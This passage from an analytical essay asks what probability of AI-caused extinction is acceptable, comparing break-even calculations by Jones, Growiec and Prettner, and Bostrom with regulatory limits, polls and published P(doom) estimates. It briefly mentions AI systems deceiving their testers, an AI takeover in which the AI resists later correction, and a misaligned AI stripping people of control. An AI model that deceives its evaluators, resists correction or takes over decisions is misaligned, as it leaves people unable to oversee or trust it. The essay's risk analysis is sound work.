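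Critics on LessWrong argued that nearly everyone cares whether humanity continues. One predicted that practically any politician would call universal infertility, the case Scheffler imagined, a catastrophe. Bostrom replied that governments spend much more on present citizens than on climate change or nuclear waste, and leave large debts to the next generation. The critic answered that caring less about later people is very different from not minding if there are no later people. Both are right about government budgets, but the spending figures don't show that people are indifferent to extinction.

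### Limits borrowed from safety regulation

Another way to set a limit is to use the risk that regulators already allow from dangerous technology. The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues for holding AI developers to the kind of standard that governments set for operators of nuclear power stations. Under safety goals that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted in 1986, a reactor should add no more than 0.1 percent to a nearby resident's risk of accidental death. At the accident rates of the time, this limit was about one in two million a year. The same limit applied to AI would allow a total risk of about 0.002 percent over forty years.

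Regulators often set stricter limits for accidents that kill many people at once. A Dutch guideline for chemical plants keeps the yearly probability of an accident with at least N deaths below 0.001/N². The limit is one in 100,000 for ten deaths and one in ten million for a hundred. For eight billion deaths it would be roughly one in 10²³, far lower than the chance that a natural disaster wipes out humanity in any given year. The formula was not designed for extinction and gives no useful limit for it.

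In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr compared the risks people accept from technologies with the benefits they get in return. He estimated that people tolerate about a thousand times more risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, than from those that others impose on them. If that ratio applied here, someone who would choose a 2 percent risk for themselves would accept only 0.002 percent from a company, which happens to match the figure from the nuclear goals. Later psychologists attributed much of Starr's gap to dread and to the number of people an accident could kill. Extinction would score high on both, so their explanation doesn't justify a looser limit.

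These standards fit superintelligence badly in one respect, because a country that refuses to license a reactor can get its electricity another way, while Bostrom's patient will die without the operation. Medicine allows much higher risks in such cases, and some leukaemia patients accept a transplant that has a 10 percent or greater chance of killing them. But those patients consent to the treatment, as do the people in nearly all the examples that support a high limit. The limits for people who haven't agreed are thousands of times lower.

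Developers would also have trouble proving that they met a strict limit. Showing by testing alone that a part fails less than once in a million uses would take about three million tests without a failure. Even a 2 percent limit would take about 150. Developers can't launch superintelligence 150 times as a test, so the evidence would have to come from understanding how the system works. Häggström thinks present methods can't provide that evidence. Testers can't cover every situation, a capable system might deceive them, and a company has to run a model internally before testing it.

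Governments haven't yet chosen a limit. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that society must first agree on what trade-off between risks and benefits it accepts, and that AI policy has largely skipped this step. Meanwhile, AI developers use safety-engineering terms for thresholds that outsiders can't verify.

### What surveys have asked

Häggström predicts that if you asked ordinary people what risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000, most would think the question absurd. He may be right, but pollsters apparently haven't asked that question. They have asked Americans whether companies should build superhuman AI and how likely such AI is to cause extinction.

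The polling firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. The results are in the Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). The institute campaigns for limits on advanced AI. Respondents first read a description of superhuman AI, which said that proponents expect "enormous benefits" and critics warn of "extreme risks". They then rated reasons for and against building it:

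| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| "Ending disease, aging, and death" | 58% a good reason to develop it, 22% a bad one |
| "Potential extinction of humanity" | 66% a good reason not to develop it, 23% a bad one |
| Whether and how to develop it | 64% never, or only after confirming that people can control it and make it safe |

The 64 percent includes 30 percent who said never. Only 5 percent wanted development "as quickly as possible", according to the institute's summary, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). About 73 percent wanted testing like that for new medicines. Most respondents therefore wanted proof of safety first, but the questions gave no probabilities, so we can't tell whether respondents would regard a 1 percent risk as safe.

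The age pattern is the reverse of what self-interest would predict on Bostrom's account. Of those who wanted no superhuman AI, or none without proof of safety, 45 percent were 55 or older. Those who favoured building it under current conditions were younger, with 39 percent between 18 and 34. Bostrom had warned that stated preferences might not follow narrow self-interest, because people differ in how dangerous they think AI is and may care about grandchildren or later generations. Older people may also doubt that the treatments would arrive in time for them. The survey can't separate these explanations.

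People who think AI is likely to cause human extinction may not treat it as a top political issue. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), the pollster Lakshya Jain reported on interviews with 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Of these, 27 percent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 percent named AI among their two most important issues. The title goes too far in saying that voters don't care, since a voter can fear extinction and still put rent and health care first, perhaps because the danger seems distant or because no candidate offers a way to reduce it.

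Poll answers also depend heavily on the comparison a pollster chooses. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) compares a 10 percent P(doom) with the same odds for a plane, a drug and a nuclear reactor, and notes that almost nobody would accept them in any of these cases. Respondents who thought of the plane would probably name a tiny acceptable risk, while those who thought of a dying patient would name a larger one.

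Health economists use a method called the standard gamble, which could help here. They ask people to choose between their present health and a treatment that either cures or kills them, and vary the odds until the two seem equally good. A pollster could offer a much longer life instead of a cure and ask the question twice, first with only the respondent at risk and then with everyone sharing a single outcome. If people accepted a 10 percent risk of death for themselves but only 0.1 percent for humanity, the gap would measure how much they care about other people's consent and the survival of the world, two concerns that Bostrom's formula leaves out.

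## The calculations compared: which assumptions move the figure

Jones, Growiec and Prettner and Bostrom all weigh the value of success (S) against the value of the baseline (W) and the value of a catastrophe (C), but they put different things into each. Their main results are:

| Calculation | Figure | Baseline | What success brings | Curvature | Discount rate | Who counts | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
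| Jones, running time | 33% | Turning the AI off, with no more growth | 10% growth for 40 years | 1, over consumption | No effect | A constant population | Everyone dies, at a risk of 1% a year |
| Jones, launch | 4.9% | Never launching | 10% growth | 2, over consumption | 1% | Everyone, including people born later | Everyone dies on launch day |
| Jones, launch | 29% | Never launching | 10% growth, half the mortality | 2, over consumption | 1% | Same | Same |
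| Jones, launch | 91% | Never launching | Infinite consumption, half the mortality | 2, over consumption | −0.45% | Same | Same |
| Growiec and Prettner | 45% | No takeover | 30% growth | 1, over consumption | 3% | Whoever is alive, however many | Everyone dies at takeover |
| Growiec and Prettner | 0.28% | No takeover | 30% growth | 1.5, over consumption | 3% | Same | Same |
| Growiec and Prettner | 1.2% | No takeover | 30% growth | 1.5, over consumption | 3% | Same | Everyone dies 50 years later |
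| Bostrom, go/no-go | 97% | Never launching | 1,400 years of life instead of 40 | None | 0 | People alive now | Everyone dies on launch day |
| Bostrom, go/no-go | 44% | Never launching | Same | None | 3% | Same | Same |
| Bostrom, timing | 19% | Waiting while the risk falls 10% a year | Same | None | 0 | Same | Same |

The 44 and 19 percent figures follow from Bostrom's formulas, though he doesn't print them. The 33 percent is the total risk that Jones's planner accepts, so it isn't strictly a break-even probability. Jones subtracts the birth rate from his discount rates and then adds ordinary mortality to them.

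Growiec and Prettner leave the number of people out of their sum. They note that a planner who counts every person equally can use the same results after subtracting population growth from the discount rate. At a curvature of 1.5, even lowering the rate from 3 to 1 percent would only reduce the tolerable risk from 0.28 to 0.22 percent.

### Ranking the assumptions

Odds are better than percentage points for ranking these assumptions. The break-even formula then becomes

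p∗ / (1 − p∗) = (S − W) / (W − C)

The break-even odds are the gain from success divided by the loss from catastrophe, both measured from the baseline. If success is worth S = 100, the baseline W = 60 and catastrophe C = 0, the gain is 40 and the loss is 60, and odds of 40 to 60 are a probability of 40 percent. Raising the break-even probability from 97 to 99.7 percent requires the ratio of gain to loss to increase about tenfold, as does raising it from 0.3 to 3 percent.

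Each row below changes one assumption and keeps the rest:

| Assumption | Change | Break-even probability | Change in odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who counts, if a safe launch is possible in a century | From people alive now to everyone over a billion years | 97% to 0.0001% | 30 million times |
| Curvature over consumption (Growiec and Prettner) | From 1 to 2 | 45% to 0.001% | 70,000 times |
| Baseline (Bostrom) | From never launching to waiting while the risk falls 10% a year | 97% to 19% | 150 times |
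| Length of life after success (Bostrom) | From 60 to 1,400 years | 33% to 97% | 70 times |
| Value of a year of life (Growiec and Prettner, curvature 1.5) | From 430 to 6 years of consumption | 0.28% to 16% | 70 times |
| Discount rate (Bostrom) | From 0 to 3% | 97% to 44% | 40 times |
| Curvature over life-years (Bostrom) | From 0 to 0.26 | 97% to 93% | 3 times |
| Speed of growth (Jones, curvature 2) | From 10% a year to infinite consumption | 4.9% to 7.1% | 1.5 times |

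Counting later generations changes the break-even probability the most, but only if people can still launch safely later. If refusing now meant that nobody ever launched, counting later generations would hardly change the figure.

Curvature affects Growiec and Prettner's results so much because in their model it also determines the value of life. A year of life is worth about 11 years of consumption at a curvature of 1, and about 47,000 at a curvature of 2. Jones keeps the value at 6 years of consumption for both curvatures. In his launch model, raising the curvature from 1.01 to 2 lowers the break-even odds only about tenfold, or threefold if AI also halves mortality. Growiec and Prettner also try a curvature of 0.7. With their baseline growth and discount rates, explosive growth then has infinite value, so the planner accepts any risk short of certain extinction.

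They concede another problem with relying on this number. Their model uses a single curvature to describe both people's willingness to give up consumption now for more later and humanity's willingness to risk extinction, but someone could be patient about money and terrified of extinction. They suggest a more general kind of utility function that separates the two attitudes, but they don't calculate the results.

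Discounting can move the figure in either direction. With log utility, Growiec and Prettner's planner tolerates a risk of 88 percent at a discount rate of 0.2 percent and 45 percent at a rate of 3 percent, because a more patient planner gains more from future growth. At a curvature of 1.5 the effect reverses, and the planner tolerates 0.08 percent at the lower rate and 0.28 percent at the higher one. People are then already close to the ceiling on welfare, so patience mostly increases what they have to lose. The patient planner would accept certain extinction only if it came at least 3,567 years after the takeover, compared with 196 years for the planner with the 3 percent rate.

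### From 0.28 percent to 97 percent

A few of these choices account for the whole gap between Growiec and Prettner's baseline and Bostrom's best-known figure. The steps below turn one calculation into the other. The intermediate results are calculated here, not taken from published work.

| Step | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| Growiec and Prettner's baseline | 0.28% |
| Value a year of life at 6 years of consumption | 16% |
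| Count only people alive now, and let success raise their life expectancy from 40 to 1,400 years | 54% |
| Stop discounting later years | 98% |
| Leave out the gains in income, which gives Bostrom's result | 97% |
| Let people wait while the risk falls by 10% a year | 19% |

Income matters a lot in the second row, where it is the only benefit, and very little in the fifth. The first step is the easiest to justify, because it replaces a value of life that nobody observes with one that Jones takes from what people pay for safety. Stopping all discounting is harder to defend, since many people care less about their distant future.

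### Benefits that may not arrive

The calculations in the first table assume that a launch brings its full benefit unless it kills everyone. But a superintelligence could be harmless and still fail to stop ageing. Suppose that success has only a 10 percent chance of bringing 1,400 years of life and otherwise changes nothing. None of the authors works out this case, but Bostrom's numbers are enough to do it:

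S = 0.1 × 1,400 + 0.9 × 40 = 176 years

p∗ = 1 − 40/176 = 77 percent

At a 3 percent discount rate, the two lifespans are worth 18.2 and 32.6 years:

S = 0.1 × 32.6 + 0.9 × 18.2 = 19.6 years

p∗ = 1 − 18.2/19.6 = 7 percent

These match the earlier figures for a treatment that certainly works but reaches only a tenth of people, because the average gain is the same. The break-even odds fall in proportion to the chance that the benefit arrives:

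| Chance that success brings 1,400 years | No discounting | 3% discounting |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 97% | 44% |
| 50% | 94% | 28% |
| 25% | 89% | 17% |
| 10% | 77% | 7% |
| 1% | 25% | 0.8% |

Without discounting, the break-even odds of catastrophe are 34 to 1, so a tenfold cut still leaves 3.4 to 1. At a 3 percent discount rate, they are only 0.8 to 1 before the cut. The same cut would lower Jones's break-even probabilities from 29 percent to about 4 percent and from 4.9 percent to about 0.5 percent.

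If people can also wait while the risk falls by 10 percent a year, the launch-now threshold drops from 15 to 2.5 percent with 3 percent discounting, but only from 19 to 15 percent without discounting.

### Catastrophes better or worse than extinction

Most of these calculations set C, the value of a catastrophe, at zero. If S = 100 and W = 60, the break-even probability is then 40 percent. It falls to 20 percent if the catastrophe is worse than death and C is −100. A catastrophe with many survivors might be worth 30, which would make the break-even probability 40/70, or 57 percent. If the survivors lived as well as they would have without superintelligence, C would be 60, and no probability of catastrophe would be too high. These values are only illustrations.

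The commenter under Bostrom's LessWrong post who feared inescapable servitude thought such outcomes would be typical of near misses in AI safety. Another replied that rulers would have no economic use for servants once machines did everything better, so their only motives would be cruelty or indifference. The first answered that rulers have often wanted to feel superior, even to their own detriment. A further commenter pointed out that medicine able to cure ageing could also keep people alive in misery, which would prolong the worst outcomes as well as the best.

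Outcomes worse than death need to be fairly common to change the figure much. Suppose that nine catastrophes in ten kill everyone and the tenth brings 1,400 years as bad as the years after success would be good. C then averages −140 years, and the break-even probability falls from 97 to 88 percent without discounting and from 44 to 40 percent at a 3 percent discount rate.

How a calculation treats survivors can change the figure much more. Growiec and Prettner count permanent loss of human control as "doom" alongside extinction, and they give both a value of zero. In one of their scenarios, the AI stops working and people who have come to depend on it have to rebuild by hand. Growiec and Prettner accept that humanity might survive this.

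Suppose instead that a misaligned AI takes every important decision away from people but keeps them exactly as rich as they are today. At a curvature of 1.5, that future is worth 66.36 in Growiec and Prettner's units, compared with 66.43 for the baseline and 66.62 for success. The tolerable probability would be

(66.62 − 66.43) / (66.62 − 66.36) = 73 percent

instead of 0.28 percent. Most people would find 73 percent far too high, because they would mind losing control even if they stayed rich. The model measures welfare only by consumption, so it gives that loss no weight.

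### The link between benefit and risk

A break-even calculation fixes the benefit and solves for the risk, but both come from the same capabilities. Jones writes that AI seems most likely to threaten humanity's existence in the same world where it raises living standards enormously. A system that could design a cure for ageing could probably also design a deadly virus. The connection is even tighter in Growiec and Prettner's scenarios, where explosive growth comes only after an AI takeover.

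As a result, a system can pass the break-even test and still be a bad choice. Suppose people could build one of three systems, with 3 percent discounting and invented risks that rise with capability:

| System | Life expectancy after success | Risk of extinction | Break-even against never launching | Expected value in discounted years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 years | 0 | | 18.2 |
| Weak | 60 years | 2% | 15% | 21.0 |
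| Medium | 200 years | 15% | 36% | 24.3 |
| Strong | 1,400 years | 40% | 44% | 19.5 |

Each of the three systems has a risk below its break-even probability, but the strong system is worse than either of the others. If people could build the medium system instead, the break-even probability for the strong one would fall from 44 to 25 percent.

In Jones's launch model, the extra benefit of a stronger system is small when curvature is 2 and lives don't get longer. A planner who could have 10 percent growth with no risk would accept at most a 2.4 percent risk of extinction to get infinite consumption instead.

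The link between an AI's danger and its power also matters when nobody knows how powerful the AI will be. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that an AI is powerful enough to stop ageing, and that only an AI that powerful could kill everyone, while a weaker one would change nothing. Launching then raises life expectancy if the risk from a powerful AI is below 97 percent, or 9.7 percent overall. If the danger did not depend on the AI's power, the limit on overall risk would be 77 percent, as in the case of uncertain benefits. At a 3 percent discount rate, the link lowers the limit from 7 to 4.4 percent. The limit is lower because catastrophe can happen only when success would have been valuable.

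The link between benefit and risk may be weaker for some systems. An AI trained only to discover drugs might bring much of the gain in life expectancy without being able to take over. Jones's figures for longer lives would then support building that system, but not necessarily a general superintelligence.

### Published estimates of P(doom)

The most recent estimate that Growiec and Prettner cite comes from Metaculus, a website where the public forecasts events. In March 2026 its mean forecast was a 5 percent chance that humanity would die out, or nearly so, by 2100, with AI accounting for about 3 percentage points. That may be optimistic, because no one would be left to penalize forecasters who wrongly predicted survival. In the survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers mentioned earlier, the median estimate was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question.

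Most estimates by well-known individuals come from interviews and public remarks. Growiec and Prettner take theirs, which run from under 0.01 percent to over 95 percent, from a list kept by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development. Shane Legg, the chief AGI scientist at Google DeepMind, has said 5 to 50 percent. Growiec and Prettner also cite a 2025 survey of AI experts by Severin Field, who attributes part of the disagreement to how familiar the experts are with AI safety arguments. He found two camps, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and another that sees it as an uncontrollable agent.

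P(doom) is lower than the risk given a launch, which is the number to compare with a break-even probability. Growiec and Prettner match several published estimates to illustrative probabilities for their four steps (AI arrives, takes over, has bad goals from the start, or can't be corrected later). They stress that these probabilities are their own and not the views of the people named. Dividing out the early steps gives the risk at each later stage:

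| Source of the estimate | Published P(doom) | Risk if transformative AI arrives | Risk if it also takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | under 0.01% | 0.02% | 2% |
| Superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) | 0.38% | 1.9% | 19% |
| Elon Musk, head of xAI | 10–20% | 15% | 19% |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 10–25% | 20% | 65% |
| Yoshua Bengio, AI researcher | 20% | 38% | 75% |
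| Geoffrey Hinton, AI researcher | 50% | 68% | 76% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | over 95% | 100% | 100% |

In these illustrations, the superforecasters' P(doom) is about a fortieth of Musk's, but both imply the same risk once an AI has taken over. The estimates differ in how likely AI is to arrive and to take over. Growiec and Prettner's limits apply to the last column, and those of Jones and Bostrom apply to the third.

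The next table compares the break-even figures with risks across the published range:

| Calculation | Break-even | 2% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 50% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growiec and Prettner, curvature 1.5 | 0.28% | stop | stop | stop | stop | stop | stop |
| Jones, curvature 2, income only | 4.9% | launch | stop | stop | stop | stop | stop |
| Bostrom, no discounting, able to wait | 19% | launch | launch | launch | wait | wait | wait |
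| Jones, curvature 2, mortality halved | 29% | launch | launch | launch | launch | stop | stop |
| Bostrom, 3% discounting | 44% | launch | launch | launch | launch | stop | stop |
| Growiec and Prettner, log utility | 45% | launch | launch | launch | launch | stop | stop |
| Bostrom, no discounting | 97% | launch | launch | launch | launch | launch | launch |

Growiec and Prettner's planner with a curvature of 1.5 would refuse to launch even at the 2 percent that goes with LeCun's estimate. Bostrom's undiscounted calculation favours launching over never launching at every estimate except Yudkowsky's. The first result depends on valuing a year of life at $20 million, and the second on not discounting later centuries. These are the assumptions that are hardest to defend.

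For the figures in between, small differences can change the answer. The Metaculus forecast of 3 points implies a 3.75 percent risk from building superintelligence if the chance that anyone builds it by 2100 is 80 percent, and a 6 percent risk if that chance is 50 percent. Jones's planner who gains only income has a break-even risk of 4.9 percent, so it would launch in the first case and refuse in the second. It would also refuse at the researchers' lower median of 5 percent.

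Several heads of AI companies have given estimates of 10 to 25 percent for the risk of catastrophe, a range that includes Bostrom's threshold for launching immediately. If the risk falls by 10 percent a year, people alive now do best if the launch is immediate when the risk starts at 10 percent, and if it is delayed by nearly three years when the risk starts at 25 percent. Using today's actual death rate instead of the higher rate Bostrom uses, the best waits are about 5 years and 14 years, respectively.
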